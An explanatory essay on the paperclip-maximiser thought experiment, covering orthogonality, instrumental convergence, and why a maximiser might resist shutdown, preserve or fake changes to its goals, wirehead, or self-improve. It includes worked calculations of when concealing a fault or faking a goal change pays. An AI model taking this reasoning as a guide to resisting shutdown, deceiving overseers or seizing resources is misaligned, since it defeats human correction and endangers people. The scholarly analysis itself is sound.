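# Why a paperclip-maximising AI would protect and improve itself, and why that could threaten human survival

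## What is a paperclip maximiser, and what is it meant to show?

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence (AI) whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. Philosophers and AI researchers use it as a thought experiment about machines far more capable than people. The argument is that such a machine would have reason to keep itself running and make itself more capable, even though it places no value on its own life. People could die as a result, without the machine bearing them any ill will, because they can switch it off and because their bodies and everything they live on are made of matter that could become paperclips.

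### Where the example comes from

The best-known version comes from a short conference paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which mentions paperclips twice. The first mention is in a list of ways superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from other technologies. One difference is that its motives need not resemble ours. It could serve humanity with no desire to revolt, or it could have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making paperclips, and resist any attempt to change that goal. The second mention describes an accident in which a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

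Neither passage is a forecast. Bostrom called the paper a "cartoonish sketch" and ended it by recommending that people build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, partly because it could help against other dangers. He has since stressed that he does not think the paperclip scenario as such will necessarily happen. The object is deliberately dull. According to the *Paperclip maximizer* page on the wiki of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, paperclips suit the purpose because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser and because, unlike a cure for cancer, paperclips stir little emotion.

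It is unclear who thought of the paperclip maximiser first. That older wiki page credits Bostrom with the first description, while its successor, the LessWrong wiki's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with the first mention. Yudkowsky referred in passing to an AI devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips on the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that opened on 28 July. But academics submit conference papers months ahead, so Bostrom may have written his first. Yudkowsky remembers sending a still earlier and fuller message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody seems to have found it.

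Bostrom and Yudkowsky also draw different lessons. In Bostrom's example, the designers accidentally specify the wrong goal. According to the LessWrong wiki, Yudkowsky had in mind a case where people give an AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on something that looks arbitrary to us, such as tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. More careful instructions might prevent the first failure but would not be enough to prevent the second. This difference matters less for the argument about survival, which starts once the machine has the goal.

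Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested an older, related example, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report in their textbook on AI. A program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, which would also turn resources into paperclips, this program would use them purely as a means to find a proof.

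### The terms of the argument

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. If a woman buys a plane ticket to see her brother, the visit is her final goal (or near enough), and she would have no use for the ticket if he came to her instead. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays, uses air travel to counter the common mistake of thinking that an agent needs a special urge to pursue each instrumental goal. Passengers buy tickets without a special urge to buy tickets, and a machine likewise needs no built-in urge to survive in order to act in ways that keep it running.

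A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky gives the machine a utility function proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by how long each one lasts. A thousand clips that last ten years score 10,000 clip-years. Three thousand that rust away after two years score 6,000, so the machine prefers the smaller pile. For most purposes, we can ignore rust and just count clips.

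Plans rarely have certain results, which is why the argument also needs *expected utility*: the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

Suppose plan A yields 100 paperclips for certain, while plan B has a one-half chance of yielding 300 and otherwise yields none. B's expected utility is 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150, against 100 for A. A *maximiser* is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it would choose B, even if B's expected utility were only 100.01. If B also destroyed a village, its expected utility would be the same, because the utility function counts only paperclips.

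No real machine could check every possible action, but Yudkowsky notes that a paperclip maximiser only has to prefer, among the actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), the transcript of a podcast conversation, he reduces the idea to two factual questions: how many paperclips result from a given policy, and which policy leads to a very large number of them? On his account, a system only needs to keep working out the answer to the second question and acting on it to be a paperclip maximiser.

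*Optimisation power* is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes that rank high by its own goal. If two machines get the same wire and the same week, and one makes 1,000 clips while the other makes 50,000, the second has more optimisation power, at least when working with wire. Luke Muehlhauser (2012) uses the phrase for a common conception of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He adds that if two agents achieve equally much, and one needs far less computing to do it, that one seems more intelligent. But the threat to humans comes from how far a machine can steer the world, however much computing it needs.

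### Why a clever machine could have a pointless goal

The *orthogonality thesis*, as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that intelligence and final goals are independent axes, so "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so moving along one axis leaves your position on the other unchanged. The thesis is the usual answer to many people's first reaction, which is that a machine clever enough to take over the planet would be clever enough to see that paperclips are not worth it.

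By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He argues that a search for good plans can serve any end. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky imagines a visitor from another dimension who offers our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we make. We would become very good at making paperclips, and we would also go on growing food and doing science, since starving or ignorant people make fewer of them. Yudkowsky claims that a machine that valued paperclips for their own sake could plan just as well as people paid to make them.

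The main philosophical objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to understand what is right, and that this understanding would motivate it to act accordingly. This view still has defenders. Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence*, which defends a narrower version of the thesis, cites work on AI morality that starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's claim that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being or else contradict itself. If that claim is true, a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser would reason that it should give up its goal, and would do so.

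Bostrom replies first by citing David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. He then argues that even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a highly intelligent system might never form them. Bostrom can also grant that a fully rational agent would respond to moral facts, because intelligence doesn't require full rationality in this sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

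The reply relies partly on defining "intelligence" narrowly, as skill at planning. Yudkowsky insists in MIRI's transcript that definitions cannot settle what a machine will do once somebody switches it on. He is right, and this applies to the narrow definition too. It shows that a machine could logically have planning skill without moral sense, but not that the machines people actually build will be like that.

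Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had to consult it. He therefore defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal, provided the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Maximising paperclips meets both conditions. Anyone who denies the claim for a given goal, he argues, must believe among other things that a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to design an efficient machine that pursues it. Yudkowsky concedes that when humans get smarter their values may well shift, so in people intelligence and values are not independent. The thesis is a claim about which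 minds are possible. Armstrong thinks it is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

### What very different goals have in common

Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, implies that an AI's behaviour is partly predictable even if it could want almost anything. Bostrom argues that achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged (*goal preservation*), cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

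Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, had made much the same case in 2008 under the name "basic AI drives". He used *drive* to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to file tax returns, even though most people with an income have good instrumental reasons to file one.

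The thesis describes a default, with exceptions, and it is easy to apply too broadly. A strategy counts as convergent only if it beats the alternatives for most goals, so showing that it helps is not enough. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. "Acquire resources" is much more likely to pass this test than something as specific as "mine them with pickaxes".

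### The argument in five steps

1. A highly capable AI has a fixed and unbounded goal: as many paperclips as possible, with no number at which it would stop.
2. It gains from staying in operation. It can expect more paperclips in futures where it is still there to make them, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent its own shutdown.
3. It gains from *self-improvement*. Better software, more hardware or a more capable successor would find better ways to make paperclips. If each gain speeds up the next, the result is an *intelligence explosion*.
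4. It can outmatch humans. At some level of capability, people can no longer outwit it or stop it.
5. Its best plan leaves no room for human survival. People might interfere, and they and the things they need take up matter, energy and land that could go into paperclips.

Steps 2 and 3 are about what would be useful to the kind of machine described in step 1, while step 4 is about how capable such a machine could become. Step 5 depends heavily on step 4, because a maximiser too weak to win a fight with humanity would usually make more paperclips by cooperating.

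Most of the dispute is about steps 1, 4 and 5. Against step 1, the physicist David Deutsch holds that the AIs people build will be extensions of ourselves, like descendants whose values grow out of ours (as reported by Sam Harris in MIRI's transcript). On a more technical point, Armstrong observes that many candidate designs, including neural networks, do not work from a clear and separate utility function, so it is an open question whether they would have a fixed goal in the sense the argument needs. The claim that intelligence does not automatically bring good values is less contested. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), whom Yudkowsky had challenged to say which parts of the case he denied, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

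The most familiar objection is to step 4. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson said on Harris's podcast that if an AI made too many paperclips, he would unplug it or shoot it. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky replies by asking what Tyson would do if he were the one in the box and someone less clever than him were pointing a gun at him. Yudkowsky has also come to put less weight on step 3. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman at its games without understanding or redesigning itself, and he takes this as a sign that an AI might become dangerous with much less self-improvement than he once assumed. So even if there were no intelligence explosion, an AI might still reach step 4 by another route.

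Even Bostrom hedges on step 5. He claims that a maximiser would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats "in many situations", but he allows that people might arrange matters so that promoting human welfare is the machine's best way to achieve its goal. He worries about how long that would last. As soon as the machine expected to gain more from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour would change, and nothing in its goal would stop it.

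## Why would a machine with no fear of death keep itself running?

A paperclip maximiser places no value on its own life, so any reason it has to stay switched on must come from its goal of making paperclips. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the argument with a robot whose goal is to play chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he starts from roboticists' common answer to nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!" A robot that maximises its expected number of wins compares possible futures. Futures in which somebody has unplugged it score very low because it wins no more games in them. An action that takes little effort and makes those futures less likely scores well, so preventing the unplugging becomes an instrumental goal.

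Omohundro later gave a shorter version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). If a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play while switched off, it should try to stop people switching it off. He says his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the logic, while some people at his lectures have stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

Bostrom argues more generally that an agent whose final goal concerns the future will often be able to help achieve it later if it still exists then, which gives it a reason to survive. He is also more cautious, claiming only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree" and "under a fairly wide range of conditions".

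Omohundro also argues that if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, it will want to stop him permanently, and that it will become a killer because its chess utility function gives no negative weight to murder. The premise about the utility function is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. Killing the roboticist would also have to serve the robot's goal better than alternatives such as persuading him or running a copy of itself somewhere he can't reach, and it could bring other people with guns after the robot.

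### When resisting is worth the cost

Suppose a paperclip AI would make 1 million clips a year for 20 more years if it stayed on, and nobody would make any clips after a shutdown. Its owners are undecided, and there is a 50% chance that they leave it running. The AI could raise that chance to 60%, perhaps by concealing a fault that worries them, but this would use wire and machine time that could have made 10,000 clips.

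If it does nothing, its expected output is 0.5 × 20 million = 10 million clips. If it resists, its expected output is 0.6 × 20 million − 10,000 = 11.99 million. The extra ten percentage points add 2 million expected clips and resisting loses only 10,000, so it resists.

Now suppose the owners would replace the AI with a newer machine that makes 25 million clips over the same 20 years. If the AI does nothing, the expected output is 0.5 × 20 million + 0.5 × 25 million = 22.5 million clips. If it resists, the expected output is 0.6 × 20 million + 0.4 × 25 million − 10,000 = 21.99 million. The AI therefore accepts shutdown. It would even give up as many as 500,000 clips to make its own shutdown ten percentage points more likely.

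In general, a maximiser resists when

Δp × (V_on − V_off) > c,

where Δp is the amount by which resisting raises its chance of staying on, V_on is the number of clips it expects if it stays on, V_off is the number it expects if it doesn't, and c is the cost of resisting. The initial 50% drops out of the comparison. V_off covers everything that happens after the shutdown, including the work of any replacement.

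With no replacement, 20 million clips depend on the AI's survival, so it would give up 10,000 clips to raise its chance of surviving by anything more than one in 2,000. Even a slightly worse replacement can change that decision. If the new machine would make 19.95 million clips, only 50,000 depend on the AI's survival. Raising its chance of surviving by ten percentage points would then gain 5,000 clips on average, fewer than the 10,000 it would give up. An AI that cared only about how many clips exist at midnight would also gain nothing by running tomorrow, which is why Bostrom specifies a goal that extends into the future.

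Resistance can also backfire. If a clumsy attempt would alarm the owners into scrapping a machine they might otherwise have kept, Δp is negative and the AI does better not to resist. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that when an AI could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity, a lower chance of winning also weakens its motive to fight, because cooperation looks better by comparison. The LessWrong wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case in which two AIs have the same goal, and the less capable one may conclude that it should destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control.

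### What the machine would be preserving

Unlike a person, software can be restored from a backup, move to another computer or run as several exact duplicates, so it is not obvious what its "self-preservation" would preserve. If a copy on another server would take over within a minute, V_off is almost equal to V_on, so under the rule the AI has little reason to defend this particular server. It still has a strong reason to stop somebody deleting every copy.

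Omohundro expects such systems to spread themselves out for this reason. Damage usually strikes in one place, so a system gains by storing its data redundantly in different locations, and by copying itself or building *proxies*, other agents that work for its goal. He thinks it would still usually want to preserve itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs. This reason applies much less to exact copies, whose goals it has little cause to doubt. But a copy can also add to output. If two copies running two factories make twice as many clips as one, losing either would halve production but not end it.

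Bostrom concludes that survival is in a sense less fundamental than keeping the same final goal. Advanced software agents might swap memories, download skills and change their personalities so much that a population of them looked more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate people. He suggests that for some purposes it might then be better to group processes by their shared final goal, as "teleological threads", than by body or memory. Continuing to exist would then largely mean that something kept pursuing the goal.

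A paperclip-maximising AI would judge its own survival by how many paperclips result. Suppose it would make 20 million over 20 years if left alone. If a fire destroys it, and a machine with the same goal takes over and makes 25 million, the result is 5 million better by the AI's own measure. If instead the AI runs for the full 20 years, but somebody has changed its goal to making staples, it survives and makes no paperclips, a loss of 20 million. Ranking the first outcome above the second seems backwards to us, Bostrom says, because survival is usually one of a human being's final goals.

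For the same reason, an AI would resist small changes to its goals as well as complete ones. Omohundro argues that a chess robot would oppose an engineer who wanted it to value checkers too, since it would then play less chess. An AI would protect only its final goals in this way, since an intelligent agent will drop an instrumental goal as soon as it learns of a better way to achieve its final goals.

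### When it would change its own goal

The people who proposed goal preservation were also the first to list exceptions to it. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, describes three, and Bostrom lists four that largely overlap with them.

An agent's goal may be about its own goal. Omohundro imagines a machine whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function is zero. It does best by rewriting that function to be zero. Few people would want to build this machine, but Bostrom gives a more natural example, in which an agent's final goal might be to become motivated by compassion.

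An AI can also have reason to delete part of its utility function to save memory, since some of it may never matter. Suppose storing a clause about how to count antimatter paperclips uses resources that could make 1,000 clips, and the clause has a one-in-a-million chance of ever yielding an extra 100 million clips. The expected gain from keeping the clause is only 100 clips, so the AI should delete it.

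The exceptions most likely to matter involve other agents. Omohundro credits Shulman with noticing that an agent in a conflict might make itself want revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and then show its enemy the new utility function. An enemy who believes it may decide not to attack. Bostrom adds that an agent might make keeping its word a final goal, and let others check this, so that they will trade with it. Other agents may also have preferences about an agent's goals, and it may benefit from satisfying them. In his 2013 article, Omohundro adds that a very poor system might take a marketer's money in return for caring about the marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed.

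People let their final goals change much more readily than such a machine would. Bostrom suggests that we often don't know precisely what our goals are, so when we seem to change them, we may just be learning what they were. But he allows that we sometimes knowingly change the goals themselves. Somebody who decides to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't especially like children now.

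### Could it simply let the goal go?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent violates means-rationality when it fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it does not violate means-rationality by no longer pursuing it.

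In one of the paper's examples, as simplified by a critic in the LessWrong discussion, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she stops painting, but she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting any of her goals. According to the paper, she has never been irrational about the means to her goals.

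The critic replies that Marian was irrational on the first day, when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall blue and knew it would stay unfinished if she lost the goal. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this reply and call it the delay objection. They answer that depriving yourself of a means you will need is normally irrational, but not when the means is the goal itself, because by the time you fail, you no longer have the goal. The critic responds that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means, and Marian fails to take them while she still has the goal.

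The critic is clearly right about a paperclip maximiser. If keeping the goal leads to 20 million clips and dropping it leads to none, a maximiser by definition keeps it. Its utility function counts clips whether or not anybody will still want them.

Another way to see this is to ask which utility function the agent uses to judge the future. A participant in the LessWrong discussion contrasts two agents, which maximise respectively

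E[Σ U₀(*s*ₜ)] and E[Σ Uₜ(*s*ₜ)].

Here E means the expected value, *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, U₀ is the utility function the agent has now, and Uₜ is the one it will have at time *t*. An agent that judges future states by U₀ protects its goal, while one that judges them by Uₜ would, if it could, immediately give itself a goal that is very easy to achieve.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) had already worked out the mathematics of this distinction in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, every action has two parts, something the agent does in the world and a choice of which available utility function it will have at the next step. They show that this freedom is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how a modification would affect its later behaviour and judges the results by its current utility function. An agent that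 meets both conditions will leave its goal essentially alone, even if nothing penalises changing it. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that such an agent has at least one optimal policy of not modifying itself, and Everitt and colleagues give a stronger guarantee by proving that all its optimal policies are essentially like this.

The condition about foresight matters because a short-sighted agent could lose its goal by accident. Suppose an agent looks only one step ahead and has two possible actions. Both make 10 paperclips, but one also changes its goal to making cakes. The agent has no reason to prefer either action. If it looked two steps ahead, it would see that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips later.

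Southan explained in comments on LessWrong that the paper's target is narrower than it may seem. He agrees that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and he doesn't predict that AIs will abandon theirs. He also finds it plausible that people will build AIs that judge the future by their present goals. But he objects that this is an extra assumption about how the AI works, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to cover even a superintelligence radically unlike anything we know. He has a point, since Omohundro claimed his drives would appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". But the extra assumption is explicit in the paperclip argument, which is about a maximiser with a fixed goal.

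### Could it bargain the goal away?

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, expand Omohundro's remarks about threats into a much larger exception. They begin with a story about a paperclip-maximising AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's). Its programmers find that it has raised itself to roughly human level and worry that it will eventually turn them into paperclips. The AGI could promise to look after them, but they would see that it had no reason to keep the promise once being switched off was no longer a threat. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity and gives each of the three goals a third of the weight.

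This can make sense even for an agent that cares only about clips. Suppose the AGI would make 20 million clips if it kept its goal and stayed on, but the programmers are 90% likely to switch it off unless it changes. Keeping the goal then yields an expected 2 million clips. If a real change guarantees its survival and halves its output, changing yields 10 million. The AGI might also fake the change. If faking had a 30% chance of working, and failure meant shutdown, it would yield an expected 6 million clips, so a real change would be better. At 60%, faking would yield 12 million and would be the better plan. In the story, the AGI decides against pretending because it is not yet clever enough to be confident of succeeding.

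Miller and colleagues argue that an AGI can sometimes benefit from actually changing its goal, rather than just acting as if it had, because others can observe the change. They imagine a villain with a gun and a "neuroscanner" who will shoot you unless your utility function really changes. They propose three conditions that will hold in most cases where an AGI wants a new goal: it expects to do better by the standard of its *old* utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its utility function.

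Because the change must be judged by the old standard, the example supports the reasoning behind goal preservation, even though it contradicts the usual prediction that an AGI will keep its goal. The AGI gives up part of its goal for the sake of paperclips. Similar reasoning could even lead it to acquire a fake weakness. If it expects enemies who will want to hurt it, it can visibly give itself a horror of green paperclips. The enemies will then make green paperclips, which count as paperclips under its original goal.

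But a series of such bargains can end badly for the original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser ally, and each adopts a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that wants as many thumbtacks as possible and no paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Judged by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks may outweigh the loss of all paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser has now chosen a universe without paperclips, though each step was rational at the time. It could have protected itself by building in a rule against any later change that its original utility function would reject, but a partner that knew about the rule would have less reason to trust the new goal.

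Miller and colleagues consider AGIs that face many equally powerful rivals, where falling slightly behind could be fatal. They think that under certain conditions these AGIs might give up almost all of their original goals and converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to survival. This complicates Bostrom's ranking of goals above survival, because here the AGIs that survive are those that give up most of their goals. Even so, the AGI in the story still devotes a small share of its effort to paperclips, which consumes enough resources to have supported trillions of human lives.

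This offers little reassurance about a machine that no longer needs anybody's trust. The pressure to compromise is greatest while people can still inspect the machine and switch it off. Miller and colleagues think an AGI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably leave its utility function unchanged.

### Why not just change the counter?

A paperclip AI presumably keeps a record of how many clips there are. Writing a larger number in the record is much easier than making clips, so a clever machine might do that and leave the world alone. Researchers call this shortcut *wireheading*, after laboratory rats that neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

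*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) explains how two AI researchers, Ring and Orseau, formalised this worry. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. The agent's utility at each step is a reward between 0 and 1, which is part of what it observes. If the box exists, using it gives a reward of 1 every time, while working without it gives a lower average, *r*. If the agent estimates that the box exists with probability P, its expected reward per step is at least P if it uses the box and at most *r*P + (1 − P) if it doesn't.

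If *r* is 0.6, the box is certain to be the better choice once P exceeds about 0.71. An agent that explores its surroundings can become almost sure that the box exists, so it will end up using the box. Ring and Orseau argue that agents that aim to observe that they have reached a goal would do the same, as would agents that aim to predict their observations correctly. They argue that agents that seek knowledge would not do so consistently. Hibbard notes that these arguments are formal in style but are not complete proofs.

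The reply is that these agents value a signal, while a paperclip maximiser values paperclips. Omohundro explains the difference with a chess robot that keeps its number of wins in a register, a small store of memory. The robot will skip the chess and raise the number if its utility function depends on the register, but doing so achieves nothing if the function depends on games won in the world. A maximiser of actual paperclips would predict that tampering with its record would leave the number of clips unchanged at first and probably lower it later, since a false record leads to bad plans. Miller and colleagues similarly say that if a machine does tamper with its "utilometer", we were wrong about its final goal, which was to raise the number itself.

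This reply settles what a true paperclip maximiser would do, but engineers would still have to work out how to build one, because a machine learns about paperclips only through its observations. Hibbard proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model. He compares this to how he thinks about his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are, which he judges from his mental model of the house. A pleasant illusion about the dogs would not satisfy that concern. He also proves that, under some usual assumptions, agents would not choose to modify their utility functions.

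He acknowledges that his solution has limits. The designers must describe what they care about before the machine has learned its model, and their description may not match anything in the model it learns. He uses two simple examples to show that such agents can avoid deluding themselves, but he doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. So the machine that people actually build might well value its counter.

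That would stop it pursuing paperclips, but it would still have a reason to avoid being switched off. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. If it judges the future by the utility function it will have then, this is a perfect result, and all that remains is to stop anyone from changing the function back. A machine that had set its own paperclip counter to the maximum would likewise have no use for wire or factories, but it would still have a reason to keep people away from the counter and the off switch.

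## Why would it try to improve itself?

A paperclip maximiser's output depends on how capable it is as well as how long it runs, so it has a reason to improve itself. Omohundro pointed out in his 2008 talk that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or finds a way to learn faster, will perform better "forever".

Suppose an AI expects to run for 100 years and makes the same number of clips each year. If it never changes, it makes 100 years' worth. If it instead stops production for the first year to work out how to double its output, it makes clips at twice the old rate for 99 years, or 198 years' worth. Starting the same project after 50 years would bring the total to only 148. With less than two years left, the project would reduce the number of clips. An AI with 18 months to run would lose a year's production and then have only six months at the higher rate, so it would make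 one year's worth of clips instead of one and a half.

There is also a danger that the AI will change its goal by accident. Omohundro warns that this mistake would last just as long as the improvement, so he expects such systems to study themselves in detail before changing anything. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the improved version no longer wants paperclips and makes none. The improvement is worth making when

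(1 − *q*) × *g* × (*T* − *d*) > *T*,

where *T* is the time the AI has left, *d* is the time the work takes, and *g* is the factor by which output rises. In the 100-year example, 198 × (1 − *q*) has to exceed 100, so the AI should go ahead unless the risk is at least 49.5%. If a year's work raised output by only 10%, the total would be 108.9 years' worth, and the AI should accept a risk of no more than about 8%. For a hundredfold gain it should accept a risk of almost 99%. That sounds reckless, but a maximiser cares only about the average number of clips.

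### Ways to improve, and when they are worth it

An AI could improve by rewriting its algorithms so that it plans better on the same computers, or by moving the same software to faster ones. It could also build better tools, run more copies of itself, or train a more capable successor and hand over the factory. A better tool, such as a machine that wastes less wire, can't change the AI's goal. Training a successor puts that goal at much greater risk, because the successor might want something else.

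Bostrom doesn't think every agent will seek every improvement. Extra intelligence can take time, storage and processing power, and an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little expertise of its own. Information that will never affect a decision is worthless to an agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

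The incentive to self-improve also depends on the size of the goal. An AI that wanted only 32 paperclips could probably make them before it finished a year of self-improvement. Bostrom adds that it might still use extra resources to check and recheck the 32 clips if it had no better use for those resources. He expects the incentive to be strongest when an agent's goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, because it might then gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future as it prefers. A paperclip maximiser always meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on its situation.

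### Why it might leave a more powerful AI switched off

The strongest reason for an AI to hold back is that it might not be able to control what it creates. The economist Joshua Gans made this argument with a formal model. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. If a paperclip AI can simply buy strength, the resources it has left for making clips are

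∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*),

where *y* is the strength it chooses, *f*(*s*) is what people of strength *s* own, and *c*(*y*) is the cost of reaching strength *y*. If each increase in strength always brings in more than it costs, the AI keeps going until it can take everything from everyone.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power at the fastest rate takes an AI that specialises in accumulating power. That specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would seize its resources to gain still more power. The paperclip AI could then make no clips, so it leaves the specialist off. It does switch on research AIs, because in the model they can't take anything by force. Gans concludes that such a paperclip AI would have to get its resources through voluntary trade, and that its existence couldn't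 make humans worse off.

Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give the specialist the goal of handing over what it seizes. But the specialist could never be certain that it had finished its job, and being switched off is irreversible, so it might keep accumulating power just in case. The AI wouldn't need a separate specialist if it could improve itself and still bind its improved self to the original goal. Gans says his paper can't settle whether this is possible, and that if it is, the danger returns.

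The conclusion also depends on a clear separation between research and power, but a research AI that finds a better way to make steel might also find a better way to make weapons. Gans doesn't think the model justifies complacency. He suggests in his VoxEU column on the argument, *AI and the paperclip problem*, that the greater risk is a human who builds an AI with the goal of acquiring power. He eventually published the model in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026.

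### Salib's argument that AI will not want to self-improve

The law professor Peter Salib calls Gans's assumptions highly debatable and tries to argue without relying on them. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that an improved AI threatens the original AI for the same reasons that a highly capable AI threatens humans. He imagines a paperclip AI that builds a more powerful AI to collect the world's steel. The steel AI begins to dismantle the hardware its creator runs on, and when the creator tries to stop it, the steel AI destroys it.

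Salib points out that giving the new machine the same goal may not prevent conflict, depending on how the goal is worded. If the original values only the clips it makes itself, a new machine with a copy of that goal will value only the clips that *it* makes, and the two will compete for wire. Salib expects such self-referring goals to be common, because training usually has to reward a system for what it does, and a system rewarded whenever anyone made a paperclip would learn very little. But he accepts that if both machines value every clip in the universe, they have the same final goal. The standard paperclip maximiser values every clip, so it avoids this version of the problem.

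A harder version of the problem comes from how modern AIs acquire their goals. Developers train a system by rewarding it according to an *objective function*, a formula that scores its behaviour, and the system may learn to value something that only coincided with a high score. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI received rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers placed the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

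A system that developers reward for making paperclips might therefore come to value bending metal into clip shapes. Suppose it trains a successor with the same objective function, and the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value that instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but it fails by the original's goal because it diverts metal away from bending. The original can't easily copy its goal into the successor, since nobody knows how to find a learned goal among the billions of numbers that make up such a system. It faces its own version of the *alignment* problem, which is how to get an AI to have the goals its maker intends.

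Salib argues that whether this would stop an AI from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning an improved version.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Salib's initial estimate of the danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
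| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

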